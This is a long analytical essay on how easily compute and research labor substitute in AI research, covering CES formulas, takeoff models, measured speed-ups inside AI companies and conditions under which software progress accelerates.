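METR uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute. Greenblatt argues from past growth that the two inputs are not strong complements. Compute for AI research has increased by about eight orders of magnitude and labor by three or four. If they were strong complements, compute should have stopped mattering as it outgrew labor, but neither input has become useless.

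By these figures, compute per researcher has grown roughly 30,000-fold. The table shows what doubling the staff would have achieved at the start of the period, assuming that a one percent increase in either input helps equally today.

| ρ | σ | Gain from doubling the staff at the start |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.002% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 41% |

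At ρ = −0.4 or below, early AI companies would have had almost no reason to hire. If the inputs mattered equally at the start rather than today, the same percentages would describe the gain from doubling compute today, and companies' heavy spending on chips would be just as hard to explain.

A skeptic can soften this by placing the balanced point in the middle of the period. At ρ = −0.4, doubling the staff would then have added about 7 percent at the start, and doubling compute would add about 7 percent now, which is low but not absurd. Better tools also made each researcher more productive, so effective labor grew more than headcount. If researchers became 30 times as productive, the ratio of compute to effective labor would have risen only about a thousandfold, and the gain from doubling the staff at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 1 to about 4 percent. If only near-frontier experiments count,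 K may hardly have grown, and the historical record would provide little evidence about ρ.

Prices changed as well as quantities. A company may keep buying compute that adds little to its research if the compute is cheap enough, so continued purchases don't prove that compute is still valuable. The 30,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would imply σ = 1 if the price of compute relative to labor also fell 30,000-fold, σ = 1.5 if it fell a thousandfold, and σ = 0.75 if it fell a millionfold. Whitfill and Wu's baseline regression compares quantities and prices in the same way. The historical argument and their first estimate rely largely on the same trend, so a modeler shouldn't count them as two independent reasons to expect easy substitution.

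Both also describe a field that had years to change its methods as compute became abundant, so at best they measure something close to a long-run elasticity.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

AI now does enough research work that its effects should be visible in companies' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the July note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculates what this increase implies for researchers' total output. Kwa uses a CES formula with two inputs, coding and all other research work. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only coding.

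| σ between coding and other work | ρ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive version of the calculation, shows two effects that nearly cancel. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster, so producing eight times the code takes a very large speed-up per hour, but the extra code is worth less to them. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough and each line is worth more.

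The cancellation is nearly perfect only because the increase in code happens to be 8-fold. Some of that increase may come from AI writing longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers' code was 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, although this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, and the total speed-up then varies from 2.0 at σ = 2 to 2.2 at σ = 0.5.

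Many values of σ fit the same gain in code, but data on how contributors spend their time can distinguish between them. Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that Anthropic's contributors spend more than 17 percent of their time coding and that AI speeds up their coding less than 23-fold, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Actual time records would narrow the range further.

A takeoff model needs a different σ, because this one is between coding and other research work, which are both cognitive labor. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also estimates substitution between two kinds of cognitive labor, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Autonomous coding agents and earlier AI tools together raised coding activity by 180 percent, but the number of software releases rose only 30 percent. The paper puts the elasticity between AI and human effort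 at 0.25 (ρ = −3). This is evidence that human review holds back AI coding, but it doesn't show how well either kind of labor can replace experiments.

Progress in AI models depends on both compute and labor, so data on that progress might help in estimating the elasticity. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

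Even if research compute had stayed on its old trend, this result would fit almost any elasticity. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.83 times as productive, which is Kwa's result when σ between coding and other work is 1, and α is 0.45, from Greenblatt's rule. Research would go 1.6 times as fast at ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), 1.8 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 1.9 times as fast at ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2). All three are well within METR's range. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a compute bottleneck would hardly show yet after so modest an increase in labor.

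But research compute probably didn't stay on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. It also removes the information about substitution, because if labor and compute both double, research input in the CES formula doubles whatever the value of ρ.

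Outsiders can't check how far this happened, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. The company could learn more by deliberately varying the ratio of compute to labor. For example, it could give some research teams a third of their usual compute for a few months and others a thirtieth, then compare their progress. The smaller cut would mainly show how much compute matters at present (α), and the difference between the two would show how quickly the effect of a shortage worsens as compute gets scarcer (ρ). Since the teams would have little time to develop new methods, the result would be a short-run elasticity.

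## Letting the elasticity rise over time

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson says that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones. If AI research is similar, a takeoff model should start with a low ρ and raise it as companies reorganize.

The evidence from the wider economy is weaker than this suggests, since even the long-run estimates of σ behind GATE's default are below 1. Jones, whose 2003 paper Davidson cites, reports that studies typically find σ below 1 and that no single study is especially compelling. According to a footnote, estimates close to 1 usually come from studies that ignore technological change, which biases the estimates toward 1.

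Jones argues indirectly for a long-run σ of 1. US income per person grew at about the same rate for 125 years, while computers and other equipment became steadily cheaper. In standard growth theory, these two facts are consistent only if production is Cobb-Douglas. Cobb-Douglas also implies that capital's share of income stays constant, but in France, Germany, Italy and Spain it rose from about 32 to 40 percent in the 1980s and 1990s. Jones reconciles these facts by letting σ be below 1 in the short run and exactly 1 in the long run. AI research has no comparable record of steady growth, so a modeler who borrows the long-run value has to assume that the mechanism behind it also applies to AI research.

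### How many techniques add up to Cobb-Douglas

In Jones's model, a technique is like a recipe that needs its ingredients in fixed proportions. Applied to AI research, a technique turns compute K and labor L into research input

Y = min(bK, aL)

where b is what the technique gets out of a unit of compute and a is what it gets out of a unit of labor. Labor beyond the recipe's proportions achieves nothing, so σ within one technique is zero. Over time, people discover many techniques, each with its own a and b.

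Jones assumes that both numbers follow a Pareto distribution, in which techniques become rarer by the same factor with each doubling of productivity. The chance that a technique's a exceeds some value x is proportional to x^(−p), and the chance that its b exceeds x is proportional to x^(−q).

A company can reach the pace Y with a given technique only if b is at least Y/K and a is at least Y/L. If a and b are independent, the chance of this is proportional to (Y/K)^(−q) × (Y/L)^(−p). With N known techniques, the best available pace is roughly the Y at which N times that chance equals 1. Solving for Y gives

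Y ∝ N^(1/(p+q)) × K^(q/(p+q)) × L^(p/(p+q))

which is Cobb-Douglas in compute and labor. (This is a shortened version of the proof. Jones lets companies leave capital idle but not labor, and arrives at the same form.)

Intuitively, a company with a hundred times the labor can use techniques that waste labor. It then has many more techniques to choose from, and the best of them gets more out of each chip. Because of the Pareto distribution, each further doubling of labor raises the pace of research by the same percentage.

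Jones also simulated an economy that discovered nearly a million techniques over 100 years, each with ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) instead of fixed proportions. Output per worker grew 1.92 percent a year, close to the 2 percent the theory predicts. Capital's share of income jumped whenever the economy switched to a new technique and drifted down in between. An economist with data from one stretch between switches would have concluded that capital and labor were complements. Someone estimating ρ from a year or two of data on AI companies could make the same mistake.

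The result depends on the supply of techniques never running out. If there is a limit to how much progress any technique can get out of a chip, then Y can't exceed that limit times K, and the ceiling returns however many techniques people discover. The result also depends on a and b being independent. If they are linked, the long-run σ can differ from 1 and may exceed it. Nobody has measured how research techniques are distributed in AI.

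### How quickly AI researchers could reorganize

Davidson expects compute to limit a sudden influx of AI researchers only until they have reorganized research to suit so much labor. Human organizations might need years or decades to do this, but fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks, so an observer might find that ρ was close to 0.

Whether this is plausible depends on how much of the reorganization is thinking. Suppose human researchers would need three years, and AI researchers think 30 times as fast. If the work is all thinking, the AI researchers finish in about five weeks. If a tenth of the three years is spent waiting for experiments that run no faster than before, they need almost five months.

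Some delay in adopting new research methods seems hard to avoid. In Jones's model, everyone knows how productive a technique is as soon as someone discovers it, but real research methods need testing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a training run can take three months or more. A method that has to be tested on a full-size run can't spread through a company in weeks. They also mention that companies might avoid this wait by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run.

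However, some of the techniques a company could switch to already exist. Researchers know how to run smaller experiments, check code for bugs before using a chip, and stop failing runs early, but they do less of this than they could because their time is expensive. The most likely pattern is therefore a quick gain from known methods that use a lot of labor, followed by slower gains from new ones.

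The AI researchers in Greenblatt's thought experiment, who simulate experiments in their heads, would themselves run on chips. A language model performs billions of operations to write a single number, so simulating an experiment this way would take far more computing power than running it. This limiting case therefore gives no reason to expect a high ρ when the stock of chips is fixed.

A milder version is more useful. A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it, and making a prediction takes little compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. Models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive forecaster, who guesses that each score equals the previous one, and the maximum accuracy that random variation between runs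 allows. On the current trend, they would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

### Why the elasticity might stop rising or fall

The methods that need the least compute may run out first. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on a chip. If this code is 50 percent efficient, even unlimited labor can only make it twice as fast. They expect AI to help most with work of this kind, where checking a result takes little compute, and less with new model designs, where checking takes a lot. Labor might therefore look like a good substitute for compute early in a takeoff and a poor one later.

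Davidson argues that a company has many routes to better AI and needs only one that compute doesn't limit. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, build better software around an existing model, or use AI to generate training data. Each route has its own ρ, and the company will use the route with the most favorable value.

This is right if the routes are alternatives, but they may be parts of one process that all have to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary steps that each use compute. If each step uses half the compute, reducing one step's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and all further progress has to come from the other step. If improving that step requires large experiments, the effective ρ falls back once the easier step can't be improved further.

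The elasticity could also fall as AI models grow. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, although they can already extrapolate from very small ones, and further research might improve their methods for doing so. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and ask for more data. This worry applies mainly to slower takeoffs, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't make its training runs much larger.

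A rise in ρ during the first months of a takeoff, followed by a decline, is therefore at least as easy to defend as a steady rise toward 0, and modelers shouldn't assume that ρ only goes up.

### What forecasters do now

No published takeoff model appears to make ρ a function of time. Whitfill and Wu hold σ constant, and Tadepalli keeps the elasticity between tasks fixed while the share of tasks AI can do rises. Cunningham and colleagues accept that elasticities may change, but don't specify how they change, because their condition for accelerating progress depends only on the elasticities' values at a given moment.

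*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, leaves out labor altogether. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute, multiplied by a productivity term that rises with AI's capability. The same compute yields ten times the progress once AI surpasses top human experts as it does when AI can first automate coding. Quadrupling compute doubles the pace at every stage, so compute never becomes more or less of a bottleneck. (The model also uses the letter ρ, but for how fast productivity rises.)

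The AI Futures Project comes closest to including the effect. Its December 2025 model leaves out shifts toward research that needs less compute, but Lifland adjusts the output by judgment to allow for them. The model gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43 percent chance that it does so in less than three years. Lifland raises these to 30 and 60 percent.

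These adjustments can't be converted into a path for ρ because they also cover the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, which Lifland says accounts for a sizable part of the change. But he also thinks unknown errors in the model are a reason to expect a slower takeoff, and his figures combine all of these considerations. A reader who disagrees with him only about substitution can't tell how much to adjust them.

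### The reference-point trap

Raising ρ partway through a model, the obvious way to make the elasticity rise, can easily create a false jump in the pace of research. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71), if compute stays at 1 while labor grows from 1 to 100, research becomes 3.9 times as fast as at the base date. Raising ρ to −0.1 (σ = 0.91) at that point increases the multiple to 7.7, so the pace almost doubles even though the company has no more researchers or chips than before.

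This happens because CES curves with the same α all meet at the base date, where compute and labor both equal 1. Changing ρ rotates the curve around that point, so the jump is bigger the further labor has moved from it. The size of the jump therefore depends on a base date that the modeler chose for convenience.

In the table below, ρ rises from −0.4 to −0.1 when labor reaches 100. Until then, the three baselines describe the same research process, because α is raised to 0.72 or 0.86 to offset the change in baseline.

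| Baseline when ρ changes | Pace at 100 times the labor | Pace at 10,000 times the labor | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ never changes | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Original (labor = 1) | 7.7 | 36 | about 1,000 |
| Reset at labor = 10 | 4.5 | 11 | 70 |
| Reset at labor = 100 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 17 |

A jump can be right, because better methods can raise the pace with the same inputs, which is the reason for reorganizing. But the modeler should choose the size of the gain deliberately instead of letting an arbitrary baseline determine it.

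Jones's paper contains a formula that makes this possible. Leaving out a term for general productivity, it is

Y = K\*^α × L\*^(1−α) × [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labor that the company's current methods suit best. When the actual inputs match them, the bracket equals 1 and the company is on the Cobb-Douglas curve. When they don't, the pace is lower. Reorganizing changes K\* and L\*, and ρ stays the same throughout.

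With ρ = −0.4 and 100 times the labor, a company that uses its old methods (L\* = 1) gets a pace of 3.9. Methods suited to 10 times the labor raise it to 7.7, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Methods suited to 100 times the labor raise it to 10. With this much labor, reorganizing can therefore make research at most 2.6 times as fast as it would be under the old methods, whatever base date the modeler uses.

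### A dated schedule for ρ

The simplest way to let the elasticity change is to write down values in advance. A modeler might use ρ = −0.4 for the first six months after AI can do all the research work, −0.2 for the following year, and −0.1 after that. Anyone can read and dispute such a schedule, and it can include a later decline in the elasticity.

Its weakness is that the timing of the changes doesn't depend on what happens in the simulation. Labor might grow a thousandfold in the first six months of one run and only tenfold in another, but ρ would change on the same day in both. Each change also runs into the reference-point trap, so the modeler has to reset the baseline or justify the jump.

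A schedule for ρ needs estimates from at least two dates, made with the same method and the same definitions of compute and labor, and no such estimates exist. Whitfill and Wu have too few observations to detect a change by comparing early ones with late ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Repeating that survey every few months would be cheap, but the questions would have to cover changes much larger than doubling, because doubling labor has nearly the same effect at ρ = −0.4 as under Cobb-Douglas.

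### A lag

A modeler can also let ρ move gradually toward a long-run value:

ρ(t) = ρ_long + (ρ_short − ρ_long) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the extra labor arrived and τ is the lag. With a short-run value of −0.4, a long-run value of 0 and a lag of six months, ρ would be about −0.15 after six months and −0.05 after a year.

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015) give a justification for this kind of model in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*. In their model, firms can choose their technology, but changing it is costly. These costs keep capital and labor complementary in the short run, while the range of available technologies determines the long-run elasticity.

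However, labor in a takeoff keeps growing rather than arriving on a single day, so the company's methods are always somewhat out of date. Jones's formula handles this better because L\* can follow L with a lag, closing the gap between them (on a logarithmic scale) at a rate of 1/τ. If labor grows at a steady rate, the company's methods stay a fixed number of doublings behind, and the pace stays at a fixed percentage of the Cobb-Douglas value. The table gives this percentage for α = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and fixed compute.

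| Times labor doubles during one lag | Pace relative to Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 12 | 8% |

How much the lag slows progress depends on its length multiplied by the growth rate of labor. A six-month lag barely slows progress if labor doubles twice a year, but it cuts the pace by more than half if labor doubles every month. As long as the lag and the growth rate stay constant, there is no maximum speed, even though ρ is negative at every moment. In an accelerating takeoff, labor doubles faster over time, so the company falls further behind unless it also reorganizes faster. The lag would shrink as AI researchers sped up, as Davidson expects, if it consisted of thinking, but not if it consisted of waiting for experiments.

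This method needs a short-run ρ, a long-run α and the length of the lag. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute, using AI labor as a cheaper stand-in for human researchers. The experiment would reveal the lag if it ran for at least a year and recorded each team's progress monthly.

Companies may already have records that would help estimate the lag. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. With the values above, doubling compute would make research 1.8 times as fast right after a hundredfold increase in labor, but only 1.4 times as fast once the company had fully reorganized. If managers' estimates of this speedup fell over the months after a surge in AI labor, the rate of decline could be used to estimate the lag.

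### A choice among techniques

Instead of changing ρ, a modeler can give the company several CES formulas and let it use whichever yields the fastest progress. This directly models Davidson's idea of many routes.

Suppose a company's current methods have α = 0.5. It also knows methods that rely much less on compute, with α = 0.1, but these would produce only a fifth as much progress with today's inputs. Both have ρ = −0.4. The last column gives the ρ that a single formula with α = 0.5 would need to match the better of the two.

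| Labor | Pace with present methods | Pace with labor-heavy methods | Apparent ρ (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 (0.71) |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.9 | −0.14 (0.88) |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 21 | −0.07 (0.93) |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 38 | −0.09 (0.91) |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 63 | −0.17 (0.86) |

The company switches methods when labor reaches about 30 times its original level. From then on, compute and labor look like much better substitutes, although ρ is −0.4 for both sets of methods. The apparent ρ later falls again because the company has no third set of methods to switch to. The model produces this rise and fall without a preset schedule. The pace never jumps, because the company switches when both sets of methods are equally fast.

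This method needs the most data. For each kind of research, the modeler has to know how productive it is today, how much it depends on compute, and how much more progress it can yield. A company could start by sorting its recent improvements into types, such as new architectures, better training data and more efficient code, and recording the compute and staff time that went into each. It would also have to include approaches it dropped because they took too much staff time, since abundant labor would make those attractive. The modeler should let the company switch only between true alternatives, and should use a formula that combines steps when all of them have to improve.

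### Cheaper experiments

The remaining approach leaves ρ alone and lets each experiment use less compute. If experiments need s times less compute than at the base date, the formula becomes

Y = [α(sK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Raising s has the same effect as adding chips, so the formula needs no new baseline. The maximum speed rises in proportion to s, but there is always a maximum.

At a single moment, getting more experiments from the same compute can be impossible to distinguish from a higher ρ. With 100 times the labor and ρ = −0.4, getting 2.2 times as many experiments from the same compute raises the pace from 3.9 to 7.7. Raising ρ to −0.1 instead has the same effect. The results diverge as labor grows. With 10,000 times the labor, the pace is 12 with more efficient experiments and 36 with the higher ρ. No amount of labor can raise the pace above 13 in the first case or about 1,000 in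 the second. A modeler who sees a company doing better than expected with its compute therefore can't conclude that ρ has risen without checking whether the advantage increases as the company adds labor.

To use this approach, a modeler needs to know how much compute a typical useful finding took at different dates. Better software, smaller tests and better judgment about which experiments to run could all reduce that amount. But if a model already has a taste multiplier, as the AI Futures Model does, raising s to reflect better judgment would count the same improvement twice.

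The saving from better judgment is also the only one of these that anyone has measured directly. TasteVal found a 2.3-fold saving relative to the best human attempts, which shows that judgment can replace a substantial amount of compute, at least on small tasks. The AI was also cheaper, at an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The result is a value for s, not σ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes what happens when a company uses more of the same kind of labor, but TasteVal compares researchers of different skill. It also doesn't count the AI's thinking, so the ratio of labor to compute is unknown. A researcher's needing 2.3 times less compute is compatible with any ρ, because it only replaces K with 2.3K in the formula.

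Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a smaller test, on one model, Claude Opus 5.0, that comes closer to measuring substitution. They made the model keep thinking during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results in advance, set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute (95 percent interval 0.86 to 2.18), at a 53 percent higher total cost. Because the interval includes 1, the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency.

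Researchers could estimate ρ by running a test like this with more tasks and a wider range of thinking times. In the CES formula, the largest factor by which extra labor can cut the compute needed for a given result equals the maximum speed. At α = 0.5, unlimited thinking could cut the compute for an experiment program by a factor of 5.7 if ρ is −0.4, and by a factor of 32 if ρ is −0.2. Researchers could give the same model 10, 100 and 1,000 times as long to think and see where the savings level off. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether that limit rises over time.

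However, small tests may exaggerate what judgment can do in practice. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks to imitate real research more closely, two models became about half as efficient with compute, although with so few tasks this could be chance. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. A separate program then tried to run all 415 experiments. The models' top choices were the most valuable experiments more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first, so the ranking may save little compute.

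Forecasts are nevertheless sensitive to this kind of evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, leaving ρ unchanged. They assumed that the trend continues and also holds for research at leading companies. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

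## When the elasticity decides whether progress accelerates

With no added hardware, software progress accelerates if its growth rate rises as software improves. More efficient software supplies more AI labor, which raises research input, but each further improvement is harder to find. The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor determines how long the extra labor can outpace the rising difficulty.

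### The CES formula inside the growth law

Suppose AI does all the cognitive labor, so L grows in proportion to software efficiency S, and experiment compute K stays at 1. Dividing the growth law by S gives

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × Y

where Y is research input from the CES formula. A one percent rise in S lowers the first factor by β percent. It also raises labor by one percent, which raises Y by ε percent:

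ε = (1 − α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

Progress therefore accelerates as long as ε > β. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ discounts the gain and the condition becomes λε > β.

At the base date ε equals 1 − α, whatever the value of ρ. Under Cobb-Douglas it stays there. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labor grows and ε falls toward 0. If ρ is positive, ε rises toward 1. These three limits give the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive for explosive growth:

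| σ | Value that ε approaches | Condition for an explosion | Same condition with φ = 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | β < 0 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | 1 − α | λ(1 − α) > β | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | 1 | λ > β | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is 1 or above, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then have set off an explosion without help from AI. Their estimates of σ lie on both sides of 1, so they don't settle which condition applies.

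These conditions describe what happens eventually, which may take a long time if σ is only slightly below 1. The table assumes α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and no duplicated work.

| ρ | σ | Acceleration ends when S reaches | Growth rate at that point (start = 1) | Growth rate is back to 1 when S reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 90 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 69 | 1.5 | about 8,100 |
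| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 4,800 | 2.3 | about 66 million |
| 0 | 1 | Never | No limit | Never |

At ρ = −0.2, there is no explosion by Whitfill and Wu's definition or by Tadepalli's, which counts only lasting acceleration. Software would still improve faster than it did at the start until it was about 8,000 times as efficient. For a forecaster interested in the next thousandfold improvement, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is exactly 1.

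The acceleration in the table is also mild, and a higher β would remove it. At β = 0.5, progress never accelerates if ρ is 0 or below. With a positive ρ, it can slow down first and accelerate later even though σ stays constant. For example, at β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2), growth slows until software is 16 times as efficient and speeds up after that.

### If better software also makes experiments cheaper

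Whitfill and Wu's result for σ below 1 depends on experiment compute staying fixed while AI labor grows. Davidson's argument, that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers, leads to a different condition. K then has to be replaced by S × K. This makes Y grow in proportion to S at any ρ, so

growth rate of S = S^(1−β) × a constant

Progress now accelerates whenever β is below 1 or, equivalently, φ is above 0. The elasticity of substitution no longer affects this condition, because it matters only when one input grows faster than the other. Allowing for duplicated work, the condition becomes λ > β, the same one Whitfill and Wu require when σ is above 1.

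This version also avoids the implication Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Under it, a human staff of constant size could not have caused an explosion, because as experiments came to need less compute, there would have been too few people to design and interpret them. The lack of an explosion so far is therefore not evidence against one after AI takes over the labor.

The two results differ only in how much software progress stretches experiment compute. Suppose the number of useful experiments per chip grows as S^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually sets the pace, so lasting acceleration requires

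κλ > β

Whitfill and Wu assume κ = 0, whereas full proportionality is κ = 1. With Davidson and Houlden's median values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), the threshold is κ = 0.42.

There is little evidence on κ, and it is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's group that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for runs at frontier scale. If experiments became more efficient at the slower rate and AI labor at the faster one, κ would be 0.44, just enough for acceleration. But the same group's breakdown of progress from 2012 to 2023, in which most gains depended on scale, implies κ ≈ 0.11. Both calculations use training efficiency as a stand-in for the efficiency of running AI researchers, so neither is reliable. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, κ is 0 as long as companies don't shrink their largest training runs.

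Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past data may understate κ because companies expected to have more compute every year and so had little incentive to find algorithms that work well in small runs. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would have that incentive. Academic labs, which have always been short of compute, already do some research of this kind.

### A condition based on measured elasticities

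Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production formula. They ask how much faster new algorithmic improvements would arrive, in percent, if algorithms were already one percent more efficient. They call this the total elasticity, and in their baseline model it has two parts:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities)

The direct effect is 1 − β in the growth law. The paper calls the product in parentheses the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises.

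The CES model is a special case in which the total elasticity equals 1 − β + λε. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, ρ = −0.4 and λ = 1, the total elasticity starts at 1.20, then falls to 0.98 after a tenfold improvement in software and to 0.84 after a hundredfold one.

In the general model, too, the total can fall when something becomes scarce. More capable AI speeds up research less if people still have to do some of the work, or if there are too few chips to run experiments or the AI researchers. A shortage of good data can weaken the other link in the loop, from algorithms to capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues write that how easily labor and compute substitute for each other determines how fast research becomes less responsive to AI capabilities as experiment compute runs short. A company can find out whether progress is accelerating today without knowing σ, but it needs σ to predict whether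 the acceleration will last.

To apply the condition to current data, they rewrite it as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives 1.
- The response of capabilities to algorithms is about 6.5. It comes from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score.
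- The response of research effort to capabilities is almost unknown, so they solve for the value it would need.

That value is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

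An average over 16 points could hide a recent crossing of the threshold. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points brought a 19 percent gain.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all kinds of software progress count. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if everything else stayed the same. But a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labor, research effort rises 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, and we can't tell from it how close progress is to doing so.

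Another of their formulas connects the threshold to substitution. If companies minimize their costs, the response of research effort to capabilities equals

γ × share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers

where γ measures how far a more capable AI can replace a larger number of AI workers. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, reaching the 15 percent threshold would take slightly more than half of all research spending. At 0.15, even the entire budget would not be enough.

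That spending share would also depend on σ. As AI labor becomes cheaper relative to experiments, its share of the budget rises if the two are substitutes and falls if they are complements. If a company's share rose for a year or two and then shrank while AI labor was still getting cheaper, that would be a sign that experiments were becoming the bottleneck.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips. This loop could make progress accelerate even if the core loop were too weak to do so alone, but it seems weak at present. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but found almost no more after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labor kept producing gains at roughly $2,500 per one percent. The agents'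 results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research where fewer of the easy improvements have already been found.

All these conditions hold hardware fixed. If better AI raises revenue that pays for more chips, K grows and a low σ matters less. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this economic loop together with loops between fields of research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than those within AI research.

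### A limit on parallel work that rises with technology

Even if chips were plentiful, limits on how much work can be done in parallel would still slow progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI) that the usual growth models wrongly imply that enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

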